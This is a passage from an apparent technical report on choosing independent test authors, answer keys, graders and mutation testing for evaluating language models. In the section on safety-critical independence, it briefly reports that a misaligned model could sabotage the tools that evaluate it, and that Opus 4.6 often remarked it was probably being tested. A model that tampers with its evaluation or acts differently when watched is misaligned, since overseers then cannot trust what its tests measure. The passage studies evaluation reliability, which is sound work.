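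The choice of partner mattered a lot. Nogueira and colleagues measured how far each pair's shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance, where 0 means the failures were independent. The average was 2.04. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, and some pairs of weak models scored about 2.40. But no combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which passed every test with 98% of its programs. The best mixed pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. This is a limitation of voting, and the second model could still be useful as a test author.

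On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score rose from 2.04 to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more alike on difficult inputs. That would weaken robustness tests, which consist mainly of such inputs, but the scores exaggerate the difference. The score grows with the number of tests even if the underlying correlation stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, which alone would have raised the score to about 3.0.

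Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and Goel found that more capable models are more alike. The studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, even when the outputs differed, and left out the largest frontier models. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, and errors in the answer key can inflate that count. Strength is therefore a poor guide to whether two models share blind spots.

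Two test authors may overlook the same idea even when the measured overlap between their failures is low. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it.

In at least some tasks, people differ from models more than models differ from one another. Almeida and colleagues compared programs by 14 recent models with programs that people had submitted to a competition website years ago. To measure how much more reliable two programs are than one, they divided the failure rate of a single program by that of a pair that fails only if both programs fail. The table shows this ratio for two of their three tasks, for pools of programs with the same average failure rate.

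| Pair | Longest chain in a number sequence, 1 failure in 10,000 | Divisibility of factorials, 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The mixed pair did best in both tasks, and in some pools for the first task it did better than it would have if the two programs' failures were independent. This was because human and model programs tended to fail on different inputs. On about three quarters of the test cases for the number sequence, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models.

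The second column shows that even the mixed pair fell far short of independence, so much overlap can remain. Almeida and colleagues also warn that the most extreme ratios are unreliable. At one point, pairing people with small open models gave a 2.9-million-fold improvement, but nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. The tasks are short and famous, and the models may have seen solutions to them in training.

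They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made the models' programs differ more from one another in two tasks, but had no effect on how well those programs complemented human ones. Raising the temperature, like adding prompts, therefore doesn't replace using a different kind of author.

### How safety-critical industries separate tester and developer

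Engineers who build aircraft or reactors usually can't measure how much two teams' mistakes overlap, so their standards regulate the relationship between the teams. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence.

| Kind | What it requires | Equivalent for a model-written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers did not develop the system, form their own understanding of it and, where possible, use their own tools | An author model, prompts and oracle that don't come from the model under test or its developer |
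| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developer's approval | Outsiders choose the topics, set the timetable and can publish the results |
| Financial | The developer does not control the checkers' budget | Somebody else pays for the work and the computing |

DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, uses a narrower idea of independence and requires more of it as the danger increases. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, and sets objectives for each level. For some of these objectives, a tool or someone other than the person who produced the work must verify it.

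| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The idea transfers well to language models. A shop that calculates return dates could accept a test set written by a model related to M, but a hospital should require a separate author and a separate oracle.

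Neither standard guarantees that the second party makes different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students worked at two universities, which satisfied any reasonable rule about separation, and their programs still failed on the same inputs. The standards mainly protect against pressure, loyalty and the tendency to repeat one's own misreading. Because separate teams can make the same mistakes, aviation authorities have been cautious about claims of diversity. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, the guidelines that preceded DO-178C allowed a company to claim credit for using several versions of a program only if it demonstrated the benefit.

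Separation can also make it harder to guard against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 because the teams would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against such mistakes. Outside test authors face the same problem if they don't know what the model is supposed to do.

AI developers meet these standards only in part. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model's predecessor wrote and graded the tests, so technical independence was low. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic reports that its staff used the model itself, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug its evaluation infrastructure and analyse results under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it, but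 didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. A more ordinary risk is that the model overlooks a bug in a test because of the same weakness that would make it fail the test.

Outside evaluators supply some of the missing independence. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received early versions of Opus 4.6 shortly before the release. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was probably being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo had technical independence, but the developer controlled its access to the model and the release date, which fall under managerial independence in IEEE 1012.

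### Possible authors, in order of preference

The ranking below assumes that the model under test is a capable general model and that a sound oracle checks the answers. Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers and faulty programs, so the order for test authors is inferred. Before choosing, a developer can have each candidate and the model under test answer a few hundred questions with reliable reference answers, and count how often both fail on the same question. This takes little effort and may well change the order of neighbouring ranks.

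1. People and an unrelated model, writing separately. The mixed pairs in the study by Almeida and colleagues usually did better than pairs of one kind, and in the railway experiment two different methods found more than either method used twice. The two should not see each other's inputs until both have finished, or the second author may simply follow the first.

2. People who did not develop the model. They are slow and expensive, but the same comparison suggests that they find different things hard. They are not free of the models' blind spots, since models learn from human writing. Spiro found that the three models' forecasting biases across five subject areas resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87, though five areas are very few).

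3. Several models from different developers. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, votes with mixed models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 27% or less for a single model. Using several authors also reduces self-bias. The best choices are those that share the fewest failures with the model under test, even if they are weaker overall.

4. One model from another developer. This is the minimum for a claim of robustness that rests on model-written inputs. The advantage over a relative is real but small: 2 to 7 percentage points less agreement on errors in the data of Kim and colleagues, and 55% against 65% identical failures in the repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

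5. A relative of the model under test, such as its predecessor or another model with the same base. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer and a shared architecture together added about 14 points to the agreement on errors. Two Llama models on Helm, one of them probably built on the other's language model, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

6. The model under test, in a separate session. It can still find faults, and it does so more readily than the session under attack. But five programs by one model achieved an even smaller share of the possible gain than three did, so asking the same model again is the least promising way to find what it missed.

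A random generator is worth using alongside any of these authors when inputs have a simple structure, such as dates, numbers or coordinates. Most of the inputs it produces are easy cases, but it found the circle error that 18 programs from several companies shared, and it would find M's leap-year fault within a few hundred dates.

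## Establishing the right answers

A different author can supply the questions that M leaves out, but somebody still has to know the right answers. M scored 100% on the staff's questions when it wrote the answer key itself, even though ten of those questions spanned 29 February. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications by how the tester judges whether a program's output is correct. The largest group, with 317 publications, relies on a formal description of correct behaviour. Another 245 derive the answers from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. A further 76 look for obvious faults such as crashes, and the remaining 56 deal with cases where no automatic check exists and a person usually has to judge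 the output. Looking for crashes is little help with a language model, because a wrong return date looks just like a right one.

### False failures and false passes

An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle can't, in general, be both. An unsound oracle produces false passes, and an incomplete one produces false failures. When the oracle is an answer key, a false pass happens if the model and the reference answer are wrong in the same way, and a false failure happens if the model is right and the reference answer is wrong.

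Suppose the model and the answer key are each wrong on 10% of the items in a test set. The measured accuracy then depends on how often their errors coincide.

| | Independent errors, wrong answers never match | Half of the errors coincide | All errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 | 900 |
| Model right, key wrong (false failure) | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Model wrong, key right | 90 | 50 | 0 |
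| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer (false pass) | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the answer key, the model appears to fail 190 items, but 90 of these failures are false. If all the errors coincide, the model gets a perfect score and its 100 errors are hidden. If half coincide, the score happens to be right, although half of the reported failures are false and half of the model's real errors are hidden.

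Developers tend to check failures but not passes. If someone checks every reported failure and corrects the answer key where it is wrong, the score in the first case rises from 81% to the true 90%. In the middle case, the same correction moves the score further from the true score, from 90% to 95%, because it removes the false failures but leaves the false passes. In the last case, there are no failures to check.

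False passes weaken a robustness claim more than false failures do, though false failures waste time and make a model look worse than it is. False passes are most likely when the model under test or a closely related model wrote the reference answers. Wrong reference answers were the largest of the three causes of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured.

### Evidence from tests for computer programs

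These errors are easier to measure in programming, because researchers can run a correct program to get the right output. A test for a program consists of an input and an expected output, which is its reference answer.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied what happens when a model writes tests after seeing faulty code. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in three benchmarks. From the solutions that gave wrong outputs, they dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then chose the one for each task whose fault was hardest to detect. The models then wrote tests. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

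The models' tests detected 25% of the faults when the models had only the task description, but about 14% when the faulty code was already in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. In a separate comparison, adding the code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help, as models that saw the code and reasoned first still detected 13.4 points fewer faults than models that saw only the description. Having the model question and revise its own tests gave the same average result, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests that way.

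In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than tests written by a model that had seen the faulty code, yet they detected more faults. The likely reason is wrong expected outputs. A model that has seen the faulty code may choose an input that reveals the fault, then record the faulty output as correct. The study did not check the expected outputs directly, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

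The same models wrote the tests with and without the code, so the experiment isolates the effect of seeing the code but doesn't measure shared blind spots. Even without the code, the models missed 75% of the faults. Shared blind spots may explain some of these misses, but the researchers had also chosen faults that were hard to catch.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eleven models, all now old, write tests from prompts containing correct or incorrect code. When the prompt contained the task description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests were right, compared with 47.1% when the code was incorrect. The description alone gave about 72%, so correct code added very little. Most mistakes were in the answers. When GPT-4 had a task description, 97 to 99% of its wrong tests on one benchmark had a wrong expected output rather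 than a wrong input.

One result from Huang and colleagues seems to contradict the worry about self-written tests. When the code came from elsewhere, tests were 17.1 points less accurate with incorrect code than with correct code, but the gap was only 8.5 points when the model had written the code itself. They conclude that models are less easily misled by their own code.

That conclusion is weaker than the averages suggest. Across the three benchmarks, five of the eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, had a larger gap with their own code. A few extreme values also pull down the average gap for self-written code. On one benchmark, Llama 3's tests were 51.7 points *more* accurate with its own incorrect code than with its own correct code, probably because the result is based on very few tasks.

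The comparison measures only how much the harm from incorrect code depends on who wrote it. A small gap doesn't mean that the tests are good. If M misunderstood leap years, its tests for a date program would expect the same wrong dates whether or not its own faulty code was in the prompt, so the gap would be zero.

Both studies support taking the reference answers for any test set from a source that has not seen the outputs of the model under test. This keeps the source from copying the model's mistakes, but it does not prevent mistakes the source would have made anyway.

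### Programs, proofs and answers known in advance

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of software test oracles that involve a language model. Mughal and Bilal suggest that how far anyone should trust a verdict is limited by what one could cite to defend it, which might be a written specification, a separate program or only what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Mughal and Bilal rank these sources by conceptual argument rather than measurement, and they acknowledge that a faulty specification can be worse than a well-tested program.

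For M's return dates, the most independent source is a calendar program that people wrote without M's help. It can still be wrong. If it treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, it will be right about 2028 but wrong about 2100. If M writes the program, M may give February 28 days in the code too.

A test that runs can still have the wrong expected output. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 178 publications and reports that feedback from compilers and test runs helps to produce tests that run. Determining whether the expected outputs are correct remains an open problem.

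Some outputs can be checked without a reference answer. To check a proposed factorisation, a program only has to multiply the factors. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original question, so a person should compare the two.

Another independent source of right answers is construction, which means setting the answer before writing the question, as Patel and colleagues did with their step-by-step problems. For example, a program could change one total in each of 100 invoices believed to be correct, record the change as the answer, and ask the model to find the error. But if an invoice already contained a mistake, a model that found that mistake would be wrongly marked as failing.

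### Checking answers against each other

A metamorphic relation is a rule that connects the right answers to two or more related inputs. The tester can check whether the outputs obey the rule without knowing what any of them should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (1998; online edition 2020) proposed the method. It derives new tests from ones the program has already passed, on the grounds that a passed test may still contain useful information.

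One relation for return dates is that a parcel delivered a day later has a deadline a day later. For deliveries on 29 and 30 January 2028, M gives deadlines of 28 February and 1 March. Those dates are two days apart in 2028, so at least one answer is wrong. The second should be 29 February, but the tester found the fault without calculating either deadline or having to think of leap years.

The comparison still needs a correct calendar. If M counted the days between 28 February and 1 March, it would count only one and report that the relation held.

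A relation can reveal only faults that break it. For example, adding 30 days must give the same date as adding 15 days twice, and M satisfies this relation even in a leap year, when it wrongly skips 29 February. Starting from 15 February 2028, it reaches 17 March either way, which is a day late. A series of passes is therefore weak evidence unless the relations are varied.

Metamorphic relations are useful where no program can calculate the right answer, such as whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund. A shop doesn't need them for dates if it has a calendar program. One such relation is that changing the customer's name shouldn't change the refund decision. If 40 of 1,000 pairs of otherwise identical complaints get different decisions, at least 40 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong. The real number could be much higher, because a pair also passes if both decisions are wrong. If a model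 rewrites the complaints, somebody has to check that it changed nothing else, or the test will produce false failures.

### Agreement among several solutions

A developer can also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer as the reference. This works well when the model errs only occasionally. If a model gives a particular wrong answer on 20% of attempts and is otherwise right, the majority of five independent attempts will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if it gives the wrong answer on 80% of attempts, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

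Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, combine voting with a cross-check between tests and programs. A model writes test inputs, completes each test several times, and keeps the most frequent version. It also writes several solutions to the programming task and revises them by asking itself questions about possible errors. The method then runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

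score = number of tests passed × √(number of solutions in the group)

The method takes a solution from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards every test that this solution fails. This raised the share of valid tests by up to 39%. Without this filtering, only 35 to 51% of the tests that one model, Gemma, wrote for a difficult benchmark were valid.

The method treats the solutions and the tests as independent evidence, but they aren't if they share a mistake. Suppose M writes ten solutions to the return-date problem and 20 tests, and three of the tests span 29 February and expect the wrong date. A solution with the same mistake passes all 20, while a correct one passes 17.

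| Solutions with the fault | Score of the faulty group | Score of the correct group | The three wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 28.3 | 48.1 | Discarded |
| 4 of 10 | 40.0 | 41.6 | Discarded |
| 5 of 10 | 44.7 | 38.0 | Kept |
| 8 of 10 | 56.6 | 24.0 | Kept |

The faulty solutions win even when they make up only half of the total, because the wrong tests count in their favour. The final test set then looks more reliable than it is, because its three wrong answers have passed a vote and a cross-check.

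Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference program above a comparison of existing programs, and both above agreement among programs written by a single model. A developer who has to rely on agreement should therefore use solutions from several unrelated models. The items on which those models disagree are the best ones for a person to check.

### People checking a sample

Barr and colleagues describe people as the last source of answers when automatic oracles are inadequate. A person may know unwritten expectations and customs, such as whether a shop's 30 days include the day of delivery. But people are too slow to check a large test set, so they usually check a sample.

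The sample should include passes. In the middle column of the 1,000-item table, 50 of the 900 passes are false, so a random sample of 100 passes would contain about five or six false ones. Checkers should also work out their own answer before they see the model's output or the reference answer, because either could sway them.

Even established answer keys need checking and correcting. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) started with 1,000 trivia questions from a set that an earlier team had already cleared of wrong and outdated answers. Checking by hand, the researchers removed another 95 because the answers might change over time, the wording was ambiguous or several answers were possible. They also corrected inaccurate reference answers among the rest. An unchecked model-written test set probably needs at least as much correction.

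### Graders and their preference for their own outputs

Using a grader with no reference answer is the least independent way to establish the right answer, because the verdict depends on whether the grading model can answer the question. Even a model that can answer correctly may still grade other answers wrongly. Oh and colleagues had three models answer the trivia questions and then grade other models' answers. The table covers only questions that the grader had answered correctly.

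| Grader | Right answers that it marked wrong | Wrong answers that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 356 of 1,658 (21%) | 118 of 578 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 228 of 1,589 (14%) | 221 of 323 (68%) |
| PaLM 2 | 150 of 1,600 (9%) | 262 of 313 (84%) |

These models date from 2023, and current graders are probably much better at trivia. But the results are a useful warning that a low rate of false failures doesn't imply a low rate of false passes. PaLM 2 was the least likely to reject a right answer only because it accepted nearly everything.

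Graders can also favour their own outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose the better of two unlabelled summaries of a news article, one of which the grader had written. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the alternative. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and the preference rose and fell with this ability, even on articles from a different collection. When they labelled each summary with its writer and then swapped the labels, the preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed on one of the two collections.

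Recognition may be only part of the explanation. A commenter on a forum post about the study suggested that a grader implicitly answers the question itself and compares the results. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the grader would approve the other copy's mistakes without recognising their source. This is the greater danger for a test of right and wrong answers, because hiding the author's name or rewording the answer wouldn't remove it.

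Later work fits this explanation. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even when the grader and the graded model are different. Anthropic's first Petri study found only slight favouritism, though, and *Play Favorites* warns that some apparent favouritism may be deserved.

A grader from another developer should help with both causes, but probably not by much, because Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer adds little to the overlap between two models' errors. As with test authors, it is better to choose a grader by its measured overlap than by its developer.

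Giving the grader a reference answer from one of the more independent sources helps more, because the grader then only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing. If M grades its own answer of 17 March against the calendar program's answer of 16 March, it can detect the mismatch without handling leap years correctly.

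## Mutation testing: measuring a test suite by planted faults

Correct reference answers don't help if a test set lacks the questions that would expose a fault, as M's own 100 date questions did. Mutation testing can reveal such gaps in an existing set of tests (a test suite). Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, credit the idea to a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward and to earlier work by Hamlet. It works like this:

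1. Start with a program that passes all its tests.
2. Make many copies and change one small thing in each. Common rules replace a number, swap one operator for another, reverse a condition or delete a statement. Each altered copy is a mutant.
3. Run the whole suite on every mutant. If at least one test gives a different verdict than it gave on the original, the suite has killed the mutant.
4. Count the kills, then read the survivors to find out which tests are missing.

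*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, illustrates this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
min(a, b):
    if a < b, return a
    return b
```

| Version | Change | Result of min(2, 1) | Result of min(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant 1 | "a < b" becomes "a > b" | 2 | 2 |
| Mutant 2 | The line with the condition is gone, so the function always returns b | 1 | 2 |
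| Mutant 3 | "a < b" becomes "a ≤ b" | 1 | 1 |

A suite that contains only min(2, 1) kills mutant 1 but not mutant 2, which returns the right number whenever the second number is smaller. Adding min(1, 2) kills mutant 2. Mutant 3 is an equivalent mutant, one that no test can kill. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer.

A surviving mutant can reveal a case that the test author never thought of. The shop's calendar program has a statement that gives February a 29th day in leap years. The rule that deletes statements works through the code, so it will eventually delete this one, even if nobody has thought of leap years. The resulting mutant has exactly M's fault. M's 100 questions don't kill it, and anyone who reads it will see that the suite needs a leap-year date.

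Mutation testing requires a correct program. If M had written the calendar program so that February always had 28 days, the program would contain no leap-year statement to delete. M has no such statement either, so planting a fault in a language model requires other methods.

The result of the exercise is the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose a tool makes 200 mutants, 20 of them are equivalent, and the suite kills 144. The score is 144/180, or 80%. The other 36 mutants change the program's behaviour, but the suite doesn't detect them.

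### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

A test suite that catches 80% of mutants won't necessarily catch 80% of real faults. Inferring one from the other relies on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so most real faults are small. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests good enough to detect simple faults will also detect complex ones.

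Andrews and colleagues compared mutants with real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency with 38 recorded faults. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 tests, and ran each suite on the 38 faulty versions and on a tenth of the 11,379 mutants they had made. On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

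They repeated this with seven small programs in which people had planted realistic faults by hand. The suites detected between 90 and 99% of the mutants, depending on the program, but only 63 to 93% of the planted faults. The planted faults were probably too hard, because the people who assembled that collection had thrown out every fault that 350 or more of their tests detected. Hand-planted faults can therefore make a good suite look poor. The close match on Space is encouraging, but it comes from one program.

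Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the fault. If adding the test also killed a previously surviving mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

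| Result for the 357 real faults | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | 73% |
| Not coupled, but a stronger version of an existing rule would help | 25 | 7% |
| Not coupled, but a new rule would help | 7 | 2% |
| Not coupled, and no obvious rule would help | 63 | 18% |

In one fault from the second row, the program called a function that finds the first dot in a name when it needed the last one. A rule that swaps similar functions could produce this fault. The method is limited because a suite could kill every mutant and still miss faults like those in the last row.

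The link between a real fault and the score is also weak. When the added test ran only code that the suite already ran, it killed just two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. With 180 mutants, two more kills raise the score by about one percentage point, so a developer who treats 80% and 81% as the same result could be ignoring a test that catches a serious fault.

Counting a fault as coupled because of a single mutant is also lenient. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, using a scale based on how many tests fail and why. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and only about half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant.

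Suite size also makes the correlation harder to interpret. A suite of 500 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more real faults than a suite of 50, so the two rates would rise together even if killing mutants had nothing to do with finding faults. Just and colleagues controlled for a related factor, the amount of code a suite runs, and still found a significant link. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues reported that the correlation was weak once they controlled for the number of tests, although suites with particularly high mutation scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

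This evidence supports using surviving mutants to improve a suite much more strongly than it supports using the mutation score to predict how many real faults the suite will find.

### Equivalent and redundant mutants

No program can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Somebody has to decide how to treat the mutants that no test killed, such as the 56 out of 200 in the example, and that decision can change the score more than the tests do.

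| Treatment of the 56 survivors | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as gaps | 144/200 | 72% |
| Have a person find the 20 equivalent ones | 144/180 | 80% |
| Have a model find them, which also wrongly excludes 16 others | 144/164 | 88% |
| Assume that they are all equivalent | 144/144 | 100% |

The first treatment, which Just and colleagues used, gives a lower bound on the score and is good enough for comparing two suites on the same mutants. Andrews and colleagues used the fourth, but they excluded only mutants that survived the entire pool of tests, which for the program Space was over a hundred times as large as the suites they were measuring. If a developer excludes every mutant that the suite itself didn't kill, the score is always 100%.

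The third treatment is risky when a language model has a blind spot. If M compared the calendar program with the mutant that gives every February 28 days, it could well conclude that they behave alike. Excluding the mutant from the calculation would then remove the only sign that the tests don't cover leap years.

Models do make this kind of error, though not necessarily for this reason. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, try to kill mutants from ten Python projects. The model proposed a hypothesis about how each mutant differed from the original, ran an experiment and tried again if it failed. It could also declare the mutant equivalent, but it was wrong in most of the cases where it did. A person, or at least an unrelated model, should therefore check any mutant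 that a model declares equivalent.

Redundant mutants distort the score in a less visible way. A mutant is redundant if any test that kills some other mutant kills it too. Suppose 120 of the 180 non-equivalent mutants change nearly every output, so any test kills them. The suite killed those 120 and 24 of the other 60. Its score is 80%, but it killed only 40% of the mutants that need a well-chosen input. A single arbitrary test would score 67%. Andrews and colleagues suggest that researchers who care about hard faults leave out the mutants that many tests kill. This also saves money, since every mutant needs its own run of the suite.

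### Who should make the mutants when a model writes the tests

Rule-based tools can't produce the 63 faults in the last row of the table by Just and colleagues, and many of the mutants they produce are trivial. Several research groups have therefore had language models write the mutants. LLMorpheus, for example, puts placeholders into JavaScript code and has a model fill them in. Kiele and colleagues describe its mutants as more realistic than those of a leading rule-based tool. They also cite a study in which model-written mutants had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times that of rule-based ones, although more of them were duplicates or didn't compile.

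Kiele and colleagues showed the model the existing tests and told it to write a subtle fault that these tests would miss. They used 542 short Python problems from two public collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Each came with a correct solution, a few basic tests (three on average for MBPP) and a much larger extended suite. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the basic tests and failed at least one of the extended ones. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one mutant per problem. For comparison, the same models wrote mutants without seeing the tests, and the researchers also ran the rule-based tool mutmut.

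| Source of the mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Models that did not | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

This method finds gaps in a suite with little effort, though the basic tests were very thin and a more thorough suite would have fewer gaps. These mutants are also useless for scoring the suite they were aimed at. The model chose them because the suite misses them, so even a good suite would score close to zero, just as a model would score zero on a test set containing only items it gets wrong.

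When a model wrote the test set, the bigger question is whether it should also write the mutants. Otterson's *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reviews several systems in which language models write tests to kill mutants. Meta's ACH uses one agent to plant faults, another to judge equivalence and a third to write tests. AdverTest has two opposing agents, one writing tests and the other writing mutants. MuTAP, an older method, uses a model only to write the tests. The table shows how these systems and Otterson's own experiment divide the work.

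| System | Source of the mutants | Test author |
|---|---|---|
| MuTAP | Rule-based tool | One model |
| ACH | A language model | The same model, which also judges equivalence |
| AdverTest | A language model | The same model |
| Otterson's experiment | Rule-based tool | Claude Sonnet 5, followed by either the same model or GPT-5.6 Terra |

In ACH and AdverTest, the two sides work against each other but share a model, so they may also share blind spots. Suppose M writes both 50 mutants of the calendar program and the tests that should kill them. Because leap years are a blind spot for M, it may plant its faults in the month lengths and the change of year, which are also what it tests. The tests could then kill all 50 mutants, for a score of 100%, even though neither the mutants nor the tests involve 29 February. This score has the same defect as M's perfect result on its own questions. Running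 M as a separate agent with a new role doesn't fix this, and neither does showing it the tests, because M would still look for gaps in the same places.

The danger is probably smaller than when M writes questions from nothing, because a correct calendar program already contains the leap-year statement and M might alter it simply because it is there. A rule-based tool removes the need to rely on M, since it alters the statement regardless of what any model would choose. Otterson chose rule-based mutants to keep the planted faults independent of the models under test.

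A developer can combine the two approaches by calculating the score on rule-based mutants and using a model to look for gaps that those mutants don't reveal. If that model is unrelated to the test author, it helps to the extent that it overlooks different things than the author does, as a second test author would.

### Giving the survivors back to the test author

Otterson's experiment tests whether a model can fill the gaps it left in a test suite. One model, the Tester, writes a suite for a Python module. The program mutmut then creates mutants by planting faults in the module. A second model, the Critic, receives the exact code change behind each mutant that survives the suite and writes tests to kill it. This repeats for up to four rounds. Each new test must pass twice on the unaltered module. Running the test then determines whether it kills a mutant, so no model judges another's work.

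In the main part of the experiment, Otterson froze each of the Tester's 20 suites (five for each of four modules) before any Critic saw it, so both Critics started from the same survivors. When Claude Sonnet 5 was both Tester and Critic, the later rounds killed 78% of the survivors on average, with an uncertainty interval of 59 to 94%.

This suggests that most of the gaps were tests the model could write when shown the fault but had not produced on its own. It needed a list of places to look that came from another source, and the rule-based mutants supplied one.

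The share ranged from 99% on one module to 50% on another. On the module with 50%, Claude killed exactly five of the ten survivors in all five runs. The mutants it missed involve small numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Terra, starting from the same suites, killed all ten in four of the five runs. This is consistent with a blind spot shared by Tester and Critic, although other explanations are possible. In two of the five runs, one of Claude's replies hit the limit on output length.

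Averaged over the four modules, the GPT Critic's kill rate was 0.178 higher than Claude's (interval 0.039 to 0.347). Otterson doesn't attribute this gap to the GPT Critic coming from a different model family than the Tester, because the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in provider, settings and tendencies. In one run, Claude scored no kills because its first reply broke the formatting rules and its second was cut off at 32,000 tokens (the units in which models produce text). That run accounts for 39 of the GPT Critic's 66 extra kills, and without it the gap is 0.129.

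An earlier version of the analysis had made the same mechanism look like a discovery. It found 217 mutants that only the GPT Critic's suite killed and none that only Claude's killed. If each of these were a fair coin toss, the probability of such a one-sided result would be

p = 2 × (1/2)^217 = 9.5 × 10^−66

The result was an artifact of a token limit. The software limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens, which cut off the Critic's longest replies. It rejected those replies with notes that seemed unrelated to the cutoff and counted zero kills for them. GPT's replies were much shorter and never came close to a limit. After Otterson raised the limit and repeated the affected runs, 32 of the 217 differences disappeared. The other 185 were excluded because that module could not be rerun successfully. The corrected comparison had five differences, all in GPT's favour, giving p = 2 × (1/2)^5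 = 0.0625.

The formula counts every mutant as separate evidence, but two truncated replies alone had produced 32 of the differences. The automatic checks did not detect the problem, which was found only during a critical review of the finished analysis, through the question of why those replies kept failing. Anyone comparing two test authors should count each one's truncated, rejected and refused replies before looking at the scores.

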